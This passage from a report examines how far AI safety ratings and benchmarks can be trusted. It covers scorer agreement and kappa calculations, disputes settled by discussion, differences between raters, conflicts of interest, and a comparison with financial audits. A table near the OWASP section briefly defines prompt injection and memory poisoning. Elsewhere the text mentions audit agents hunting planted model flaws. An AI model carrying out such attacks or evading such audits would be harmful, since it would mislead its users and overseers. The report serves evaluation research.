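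The next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same questions but asked developers to submit reports answering them, so both scorers could work from the same report without searching for information. Agreement hardly changed, at 85.3% of 1,400 answers. It rose to 89.4% of 1,300 answers in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). By then the team had rewritten most of the questions and left only nine unchanged. Clearer questions may therefore have helped more than shared evidence did, although the companies and their models had changed too.

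Agreement was lower when the scorers had to use somebody else's wording. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises to the White House, such as to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each copied word for word from the government's text. Two of the researchers scored every company on every item, using only what the company had published, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%.

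The scorers' 75.6% agreement corresponds to an estimated kappa of about 0.51 if both passed about 53.3% of items, the average company pass rate in the final scores. Chance agreement would then be 0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502). Landis and Koch would call this kappa moderate. Wang and colleagues call the agreement "substantial", but Landis and Koch use that label for a higher range of kappas, not for percentages.

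This estimate assumes that both scorers' pass rates matched the final one, which they may not have. The result is not very sensitive to that assumption. If one scorer had passed 45% of items and the other 61%, kappa would be 0.52. The same method gives 0.68 for the first Transparency Index, close to the published figure of 0.67.

| Rating | Answers scored twice | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
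|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | About 0.75 (estimate) |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | About 0.51 (estimate) |

The 2024 estimate stays close to 0.70 for any pass rate between 40% and 60%. The 2025 estimate assumes a pass rate of 31% because scores averaged about 31 out of 100 before companies responded. The average rose by 9.71 points while companies responded, to a final 40.69.

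Vague promises explain much of the disagreement in the White House study. The companies had agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, but the text did not specify what would count as doing either. Wang and colleagues developed more precise criteria during the scoring, partly in response to disagreements. For example, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. A new pair of scorers given the finished criteria from the start might agree more often.

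Disagreement also sets a minimum for the error rate. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, exactly one of two scorers who disagree must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. This minimum is about 12% in the White House study and 5% in the 2025 Transparency Index. No similar calculation gives a maximum, because both scorers may be wrong on any number of the questions where they agree.

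### Ratings that report no agreement figure

Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve safety frameworks used a finer scale and a different procedure. Each of the 65 criteria could receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. One researcher initially scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal.

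This review probably caught slips and made scores more consistent between companies. But it did not produce the two independent sets of scores needed to calculate kappa. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% beside a plausible explanation may accept it, even if they would have chosen 25% on a blank form. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree and that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

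Such disagreements change a company's total more when one scorer is consistently stricter than when the differences are random, because random differences mostly cancel out. Suppose the 65 criteria had equal weights. If a second scorer's marks differed from the first's by random amounts, typically 12 points per criterion, the total would change by about 1.5 points. If the second scorer instead gave 25% in place of 50% on 13 criteria, the total would fall by five points, which is more than the one-point gap between the two highest-scoring companies.

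An outside scorer would be especially useful because the team's organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Readers can check the published reasons for the scores, but someone who has already seen the official score is not an independent rater.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using a panel of seven expert reviewers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and the reviewers gave letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute converted the grades to numbers and averaged them.

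Free weighting lets experts use their judgement, but two reviewers can then accept the same facts and still give different grades. An average doesn't show this disagreement. Four reviewers who all give a C produce an average of 2.0, and so do two who give a B and two who give a D. The second panel disagrees sharply about the company, and replacing one of its members could change the grade.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agree. It could publish the spread of grades or a Krippendorff's alpha for each domain without naming reviewers. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade more frankly, since companies can't identify them.

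Assigning reviewers to particular domains also affects which comparisons are reliable. If a strict reviewer grades every company in a domain, all the scores fall and the companies' ranking barely changes, but the domain can look worse than one with more lenient reviewers. The index describes existential safety, meaning companies' preparation for extreme risks from future AI, as the industry's weakest domain. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the published averages whether the low scores reflect weak preparation or strict grading. Small changes since the previous edition are also uncertain, because the panel has a new member who may grade differently.

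The rubric by Alaga and colleagues would be a harder test of agreement than a yes-or-no list because it assigns A-to-F grades to broad qualities such as credibility and robustness. Alaga and colleagues warn that abstract criteria could lead graders to give inconsistent scores, and that the middle grades may be especially hard to tell apart. For example, a framework with "notable" areas for improvement gets a C, while one with "major" areas gets a D.

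They suggest surveying independent experts, ideally more than 20, and reporting how much the grades vary. That would show which criteria people understand the same way. They also advise against giving a single overall grade, because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. This avoids one source of disagreement, though they expect some readers to average the grades anyway.

### Fine scales and yes-or-no scales

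An experiment on software security shows how much the choice of scale affects agreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors independently rated the strength of 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest). Both assessors used the same fixed versions of the projects and the same lists of permitted files.

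The assessors gave exactly the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60.0%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). The unweighted kappa is 0.41, the linear-weighted kappa 0.58 and the quadratic-weighted kappa 0.73. The linear figure is based on the average gap between the assessors' ratings, which was 0.43 levels, compared with 1.04 expected by chance (1 − 0.43 ÷ 1.04 = 0.58). The quadratic figure uses squared gaps, which averaged 0.50, compared with 1.84 expected by chance (1 − 0.50 ÷ 1.84 = 0.73). It is higher because only one of the 12 disagreements was more than one level.

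Half of the exact agreements in the published scores were cases where both assessors found no sign of the control. In the 21 cases where at least one of them found some sign of it, they gave the same score only nine times. With just 30 ratings, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

Many of the disagreements involved controls that were described but not shown to be enforced. A project's documents might mention scanning for vulnerabilities when no file showed that the scan ran automatically. In one project, one assessor gave this control a 0 and the other gave it a 2. Raters of safety frameworks can face a similar choice when a company says it tests its models but does not commit to any particular test.

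Regrouping the same 30 pairs of scores into passes and fails raises the agreement:

| Rule for a pass | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original four levels, exact match | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Any sign of the control (1 or more) | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| At least moderately strong (2 or more) | 83.3% | 0.63 |
| Strongest level only (3) | 96.7% | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same assessors' ratings, but a yes-or-no rule counts only disagreements that cross the pass mark. Under the strictest rule the assessors agree almost perfectly, mainly because almost everything fails. Both gave a 3 to only one control, so the kappa of 0.65 depends heavily on it.

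Yes-or-no questions give scorers less room for personal judgement, and a reader can check each answer against a quotation. A long list of them can also preserve some detail, as the Transparency Index does with 100. But a team may choose questions because they are easy to answer, and the easy versions may leave out what people wanted to know.

Several passes in the White House study meant little. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they could pass the items on labelling AI-generated audio and images without doing anything. All sixteen passed an item on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Two scorers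 can easily agree that a partnership exists, but the partnership is weak evidence of how safe children are.

A question can become more meaningful without becoming harder to score. Earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave a point for any clear description of several things a model could do, even one as general as "text generation". Wan and colleagues now require a list of the abilities that the developer specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. This is a definite piece of information, so scorers no longer have to decide whether a description is too vague. Their edition has many stricter questions like this, and agreement between its scorers was the highest of the three editions.

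### What discussion hides

The Transparency Index and the White House study settled disagreements between scorers by discussion. This is sensible when one scorer has missed a document, because the other can point it out. When scorers interpret a rule differently, discussion produces a single answer but doesn't show that another pair would have chosen the same one.

Scorers settle enough answers through discussion that it could affect a company's score substantially. In the White House study, the scorers disagreed on an average of about seven of the 30 items for each company. Settling all seven in a company's favour would give it a score about 24 percentage points higher than settling them all against it. Real discussions would rarely be so one-sided, but this range is wider than the standard deviation of the final company scores, 19.5 points. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the average company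 had about 11 disputed answers out of 100.

A final table of scores doesn't show which passes were disputed. Teams could show this by publishing both scorers' original answers beside the final one. Readers could then check whether the ranking of two companies depends on how the disputed answers were resolved.

The percentage agreement between two raters before discussion doesn't measure how reliable their final scores are. Measuring that would require a second pair to score the same companies, hold its own discussion, and compare its final scores with the first pair's. The two pairs might agree more than the initial percentage suggests, because discussion removes careless errors, or only a little more, if the outcome depends on which member of each pair argues more forcefully. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions could use scorers from outside the research team, which would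 test whether the written rules are enough for people who did not help write them.

A fixed rule can replace some of this discussion. When the evidence for a security control remained ambiguous, Huang and colleagues kept the lower score. Other teams can apply the same rule, which makes the scores easier to reproduce. However, it also lowers every doubtful score, which penalises projects with good controls but poor documentation.

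Alaga and colleagues also propose applying their rubric through the Delphi method, which can preserve the experts' original disagreement. Experts first grade a framework alone, then read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons and discuss them in a workshop. They may then change their grades, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the opinions of leading experts rather than the best arguments. Researchers can check for this by comparing the grades before and after the workshop. The earlier grades are the ones to use for measuring agreement, because the later ones are no longer independent.

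### Experts with different standards

Clearer rules can't resolve disagreements about what good practice is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate a language model's responses to people seeking help. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor by usual standards, and they disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

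On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was about −0.20, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. Interviews suggested that they scored the same response differently because they took different but coherent approaches, not because they were careless. One approach put safety first, another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged, and a third emphasised the person's culture.

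Averaging works well when raters apply the same standard and make random errors, because the errors tend to cancel. It is much harder to justify when they apply different standards, because an average of these three psychiatrists' scores might describe a standard that none of them would use with a patient. Reporting their scores separately, or choosing the test's standard in advance, would be more informative.

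Experts who rate AI companies could also disagree because they have different standards. One might give a company credit for research into detecting misbehaviour in models, while another might think that detection is no substitute for prevention. More training with the rubric would not necessarily bring them closer. A low agreement figure doesn't show whether raters were careless or had different standards, so a team needs to ask for their reasons. The Future of Life Institute collects written justifications from its reviewers, which could show which of the two explains a difference in grades.

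Fox and colleagues found that language-model judges can agree much better when they have a detailed rubric. But writing the rubric requires choosing a standard before the judging begins, so someone would still have to choose among the three psychiatrists' approaches.

A single agreement figure for a judge can mislead when a test covers several safety criteria. Two models might agree almost perfectly on whether a response contains an insult but hardly at all on whether it encourages an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. If most items are about insults, the combined agreement will look high. Reporting agreement separately for each criterion, along with the share of items that passed, would show where people still need to check the results.

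### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Suppose two raters each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they are wrong on the same questions, they agree on 100% but each is still wrong on 20%, so the higher agreement comes entirely from shared errors.

Two raters can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same incomplete evidence. For six companies that did not submit reports to the 2025 Transparency Index, the researchers collected the information themselves and also had an AI agent collect it. The agent missed information that the researchers had found for an average of eight of the 100 questions per company, but it found relevant information that they had missed for an average of 13. The team combined the two sets before scoring. If it had used only its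 own searches, two scorers could have agreed that a company disclosed nothing on a subject when the company had published something.

The agent was not a substitute for the researchers. It returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and Wan and colleagues needed expert knowledge to recognise this. The comparison was useful because the agent and the researchers tended to miss different things. The researchers did better on questions that required close reading of a few long documents, and the agent on information scattered across many places.

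Two language models may not compensate for each other's errors, because they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Adding more judges helps much less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of seven judges correlate at 0.5, averaging their scores reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.75 independent judges would. The same calculation applies to human experts whose errors are correlated because they have read the same papers and learned from the same colleagues.

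Companies can correct some of the mistakes that raters share. Before publishing the 2023 Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues sent each developer its scores. Eight of the ten contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points. That is reassuring, because people who knew the companies well had a strong reason to look for mistakes and found few that the researchers accepted. But a company has no reason to report a point that it didn't deserve, so this check is much better at finding scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

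## Comparisons of ratings with each other and with incident records

Comparing two ratings designed by different teams is a stronger check than comparing two people's scores on the same rubric. If the ratings are based on different questions and still rank companies in a similar order, a quirk in one rubric is unlikely to explain the result. But this holds only if the teams worked independently.

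Shared errors raise the agreement between ratings, just as they do between raters. Suppose that in each of two ratings, half the variation in scores comes from real differences between companies and half from error. The ratings correlate at 0.50 if their errors are independent, but at 0.75 if half of the error variation in each comes from evidence that both teams used. Two ratings that measured nothing real would also correlate at 0.75 if three-quarters of the variation in each came from shared errors.

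### Three ratings of five companies

Three published ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The nonprofit SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), rates companies on actions they can take to improve safety.

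| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B− | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C− | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D | 3% |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the five companies almost identically. Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order):

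Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared rank differences) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of companies. Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one rank and the others by none, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9.

Five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and five of those orders would match SaferAI's at least as well as the observed order does. A random order would therefore do as well about 4% of the time, or 8% if a strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding. Using the scores instead of the ranks gives a correlation of 0.87, with a rough 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.99. The data are compatible with anything from no relationship to an almost perfect one.

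The result also depends on small gaps between scores. In the previous edition of the index, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. With xAI ahead of Meta, the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is only 0.7, which a random order would equal or exceed about 12% of the time. In SaferAI's ratings, one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and one point separates Meta from Google DeepMind. If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places, the correlation with the July 2026 index would be 0.8. If Meta and Google DeepMind swapped instead, it would be 1.0.

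The ratings don't cover the same period either. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, while the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026. SaferAI has updated its online ratings since then, so the newest scores could agree more or less closely than these.

### Who supplied the evidence

The ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute built its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and consulted evidence that SaferAI provided, though its own panel did all the grading. Another domain used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The frameworks domain makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, so this borrowing can't account for all the agreement. A larger problem is that all three ratings rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so one misleading report could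 raise a company's score in all of them. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true.

Companies can also affect their grades by cooperating with the rater. The institute sends each company a survey and uses the answers as evidence, and whether a company responds is one of the 37 indicators. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, and they were the five with the highest overall grades. If responding were unrelated to grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Perhaps safer companies are more willing to answer questions, or perhaps answering gives reviewers more to reward. 2026 was the first year that xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but its record changed in other ways too. Another indicator partly measures agreement with a policy position, because it records whether a company endorsed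 an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

SaferAI has a closer connection to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, at 24%. G42's governance score of 38% is second to Anthropic's 49%. SaferAI may have marked its own work generously, but the score could be high even with fair marking, because people who know what a rubric rewards tend to write documents that do well on it. Another team could help by scoring G42's framework with a different rubric, but the Future of Life Institute's index and AI Lab Watch do not cover the company.

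### Scope, measurement and weighting

Investors had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six rating agencies and found that their scores had an average correlation of 0.54, whereas major agencies' credit ratings correlate above 0.9. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts: scope (which subjects to include), measurement (how a company performs on the same subject) and weighting (how much each subject should count). Measurement disagreement can arise, for instance, when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.

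Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weighting for only 6%, so investors could resolve little of it by choosing their own weights. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in individual categories, similar to the halo effect in ratings of people.

The same division helps explain why Meta and Google DeepMind swap ranks between ratings. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, a much larger gap than any in their own scores for the two companies. They attribute the difference to scope, because they scored only commitments in frameworks, while other raters also counted safety research and companies' published reports on their models. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google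 DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This explanation is convincing for AI Lab Watch. Its categories include planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, where Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta 0%, and sharing information about risks, where they scored 13% and 0%. Under SaferAI's rubric, a company would get no credit for safety research or plans that its own framework leaves out. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. It narrowed the scope partly because companies that publish more might have had an advantage, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once.

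Scope explains the Future of Life Institute's ranking less well. The institute's frameworks domain uses the same four headings as SaferAI (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance), yet its panel graded Google DeepMind above Meta, with a C against a C−. Newer versions of the frameworks or differences in measurement or weighting may explain this.

Weighting can change the order of two companies with similar scores, even when it contributes little to overall disagreement between ratings. SaferAI's scores on the four headings are 22%, 21%, 27% and 12% for Google DeepMind and 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% for Meta. With equal weights, Meta is ahead by 21.25% to 20.5%. If the third heading, treating risks, counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would be ahead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

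Berg and colleagues' full calculation won't work on the institute's index because its reviewers grade whole domains and choose their own weights. If the institute published a score for each indicator, readers could tell whether the panel interpreted Google DeepMind's framework differently than SaferAI did or only gave different weights to its parts.

Two ratings can put companies in the same order but differ on whether any of them is good enough. An earlier assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge gave Anthropic's safety policies 82% and Amazon's 58%. SaferAI later gave the two companies' frameworks 34% and 18%. The documents and criteria were different, so neither rating has to be wrong. But a regulator with a pass mark of 50% would approve both companies using the first rating and reject both using the second. In *New scorecard evaluating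 AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

### Crossing prompts with scorers

Comparing finished ratings shows that they disagree, but often not why. With benchmarks, researchers can investigate further by combining the prompts from one with the scorer from another. The scorer is a language model with instructions for judging the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this with five benchmarks that test whether a model gives harmful answers. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to measure the same thing.

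The researchers collected answers from 13 open models to every prompt, then had each of the five scorers judge all the answers. This produced 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Because the scorers judged the same answers, chance variation in the answers could not explain differences between their verdicts.

Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts. The share of answers judged unsafe had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the prompts were held fixed, and 9.9 points across sets of prompts when the scorer was held fixed. Research on sustainability ratings likewise found that measurement contributed more to disagreement than the choice of what to cover. The evidence here is modest, because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

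ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer classified 97% of answers to the benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers classified about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% as unsafe on the same prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any real answer as unsafe, whereas the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. A company could therefore report any of these percentages as its model's unsafe rate and still report every verdict accurately.

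The choice of benchmark affects mid-ranked models most. The safest and least safe models kept similar positions across benchmarks, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 possible ranks. A buyer's choice between two mid-ranked models could therefore depend on the benchmark used.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, although privacy scores correlated at 0.69 with scores for other harms on the same benchmark. The scorers often disagreed about answers that explained how something harmful works without giving instructions, such as an explanation of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information.

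Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the scorer requiring specific details gave the most consistent results across sets of prompts. That consistency is a weak reason to prefer it, because a scorer that rarely judges anything unsafe has little room to vary. The study didn't use human judgements as the correct answers, so it can't show which scorer was most accurate.

### Errors inside a validity audit

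Studies that check benchmarks can themselves be flawed. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined a common check in which researchers edit a benchmark's questions. Some edits change only the format or wording and should not affect the score, while others change the meaning and may be expected to affect it. The team divided the effect of the meaning edits by the effect of the format and wording edits. A high ratio suggested that the score depended more on meaning than on presentation.

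While auditing five safety benchmarks on two open models, the team found five ways in which its own software could have created the result:

1. **Edits that never reached the scorer.** The team changed the labels on multiple-choice answers in two benchmarks, but the scorer built its questions with separate code and ignored every change. The benchmarks would have looked perfectly stable.
2. **Answers that the software could not read.** On one benchmark, the software recognised only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Changing the format then changed how many answers it could read.
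3. **Scoring that did not follow the benchmark's rules.** One model scored 99% on a test of stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. In fact the software counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer.
4. **Faulty estimates of uncertainty.** The software resampled original and edited questions separately, losing the link between two versions of the same question.
5. **A measure that did not suit the benchmark.** In a test of social bias, the edits changed a person's demographic group, and a fair model should not change its answer. The ratio would penalise the model for being fair.

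The team introduced one of the errors while fixing another. A new scorer for a benchmark on toxic language looked for two words among a model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither word appeared, so the scorer used a default answer. Edits to format and wording then had an effect of exactly zero, while edits to meaning had an apparent effect of 0.2 because they changed the answer key. The formula divides the second effect by the first and replaces a zero denominator with 0.01, so the ratio would have been 20, an excellent result. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

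Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check, and two counted as exploratory. None could count as confirmed because the team had not yet fully implemented all six checks, so the results do not show whether the five benchmarks are valid.

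One team's experience also can't show how common such errors are. The evidence for the fourth error is weaker than for the rest because the team had no direct before-and-after comparison. Still, all five can produce believable numbers, and a regulator who reads only the final figures could not notice them. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every error they found, including the wrong result it produced and how much the correction changed it.

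### An expert ranking and the incident record

Ratings and benchmarks that agree with each other may still be only weakly related to real-world harm, so some researchers compare expert judgement with incident records. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert votes behind the list with public incident records. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project.

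About 29 practitioners rated the importance of 20 candidate risks. To compare these ratings with incident records, the team collected 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and one of AI-related harms. Language models assigned 6,639 of them to categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for estimated classification errors. The records allowed a comparison for 17 of the 20 risks.

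The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The data are thus compatible with fairly good agreement, chance agreement or slight disagreement. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions that hijack a model, often hidden in text it reads) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in a model's long-term memory) | 4 | 16 |
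| Attacks through the interface that connects a model to outside tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of AI as a weapon, for example in disinformation campaigns | 17 | 8 |

The low agreement doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because they rated importance, while the incident ranking measures frequency. A rare attack can do more damage than a common one. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records partly because companies already defend against it. If so, the experts' warnings may have prevented some of the incidents that would have confirmed them. Memory poisoning and attacks through tool interfaces are newer threats, so public records may not yet reflect how often they occur.

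The records are also incomplete. A company may never discover an attack, or may keep it quiet. Vulnerability databases mostly describe software faults, which may never have been used in an attack that harmed anyone. Most of the misinformation incidents came from the database of AI harms, and many involved AI-generated deepfakes rather than a weakness in a language model. Adding more incidents from the same sources would not correct these biases.

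Even the incidents on record are hard to count, because someone has to classify them. When the language models assigned an incident to prompt injection, they were correct about 93% of the time. When they assigned one to weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text, they were correct only 13% of the time. The report's lead author alone decided the correct category for the 1,200 incidents in the answer key. The lead author's initial judgement differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and without a second reviewer, nobody can tell how often another expert would have agreed with the lead author.

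Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because four large language models reclassified a test set of incidents and none improved the incident ranking. This is evidence about how incidents were classified, but it can't show that the public record represents all incidents or that the experts ranked the risks correctly.

The 2026 list gives the expert votes a weight of 75% and the incident data a weight of 25%, so testing it against the same incidents would partly test it against itself. The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar problem. Since July 2026 it has included an indicator for major safety incidents, so a later match between its grades and those incidents would be weak evidence that the grades are valid.

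Comparing companies by incident count also requires adjusting for how many people use their products. Suppose one company has 100 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has one million users and five. The larger company has ten times as many incidents but only a tenth as many per user.

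## Financial audits judged by later outcomes

Outcomes that can be used to check audits are more regularly available in finance than in AI safety. When an American public company discovers a serious error in its published accounts, it has to correct them publicly, and anyone can look up which auditor approved them. Researchers have used these corrections to judge auditors, but they still disagree about how good audits are.

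### What an audit certifies

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor checks them and gives an opinion. In a clean opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements fairly present the company's financial position "in all material respects", which allows for errors too small to matter to readers. The opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than certainty. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Audit Quality* that auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of a material error.

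A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already issued. In the most serious kind, called a "Big R" restatement, the company must also announce that investors should no longer rely on the old figures. Such an announcement means the auditor's clean opinion was wrong. If no restatement follows, either the accounts were right or nobody has found the error.

The US audit regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors, all experienced former auditors, select audits to review, usually risky ones. They spend about a week reading the audit team's working papers and questioning its members. If the team did too little work to support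 its opinion, the PCAOB records a deficiency. It can do so when an auditor never checked the value of a company's inventory, even if the company's figure was correct.

### Discovering an error and reporting it

In 1981, the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will find a breach in a client's accounting system and also report it. This joint probability is the product of two others:

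Chance of discovering and reporting a breach = chance of discovering it × chance of reporting it once discovered

Suppose one auditor discovers 90% of breaches but reports only half of what it finds, while another discovers half and reports 90% of what it finds. Both report 45% of all breaches, so a study of published opinions alone would rate them equally. Better training might help the second auditor, but the first already finds most breaches and needs more independence from the client, who chooses and pays the auditor.

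Most tests with planted flaws measure only whether the auditor finds the flaw. The investigator agents in AuditBench had no client to lose and no reason to withhold what they found. A high score on AuditBench is therefore no evidence that a firm using the same agent would publish unfavorable findings about a developer that pays it. Testing this would require cases where the auditor is known to have found a flaw, so that researchers could check whether the flaw appeared in the report.

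### Public measures against confidential inspections

Outsiders can't see an auditor's working papers, so researchers estimate audit quality with measures based on public information. Aobdia (2019), in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality*, compared fifteen of these measures with confidential results from PCAOB inspections and from audit firms' inspections of their own work.

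Three measures were significantly associated with both sets of inspection results: whether the company later restated its accounts, whether its profit was zero or slightly above, and the size of the audit fee. A tiny profit is suspicious because managers may have adjusted the figures to avoid reporting a loss. Seven other measures were associated with only one set, and five with neither.

The three measures' results are unlikely to be due to luck. If none of the fifteen measures was related to the inspections, and the two sets of results were independent, the chance of even one measure reaching the usual 5% significance level on both would be only about 4%. But the firms' own inspections are an imperfect standard. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that these inspections are often predictable and that audit teams work harder on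 the audits that will be inspected.

A significant association can still be too weak to be of much use. An earlier working paper from the same project, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 PCAOB-inspected audits for financial years 2003 to 2012. The inspectors found 27% of them deficient. Companies later restated their accounts in 15% of the deficient cases and 10% of the others.

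Out of 1,000 such audits, 270 would be deficient, and restatements would follow about 41 of these and 73 of the other 730. Someone who treated every restatement as a sign of a deficient audit would be right about 36% of the time, compared with 27% for picking audits at random, but would miss 85% of the deficient audits.

Combining measures helped only a little. The five best measures together had an area under the curve of 0.576, meaning they would identify the deficient audit in a pair, one deficient and one not, about 58% of the time. Adding them to basic facts about the company, such as its size and debts, raised the area from 0.586 to 0.613. The working paper describes these results as explaining 6% to 15% of the deficiencies, but those percentages are shares of the distance between guessing (0.5) and perfect separation (1).

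Auditors issue a going-concern opinion when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year. In the inspection data, 9% of the deficient audits included such an opinion, compared with 5% of the others. Many researchers had treated these opinions as a sign of a good audit, since clients dislike them and may change auditors in response. One possible explanation for the finding is that the opinion protects auditors from lawsuits and so tempts them to do less work. Failing companies may also keep poor records, which would make them harder to audit properly.

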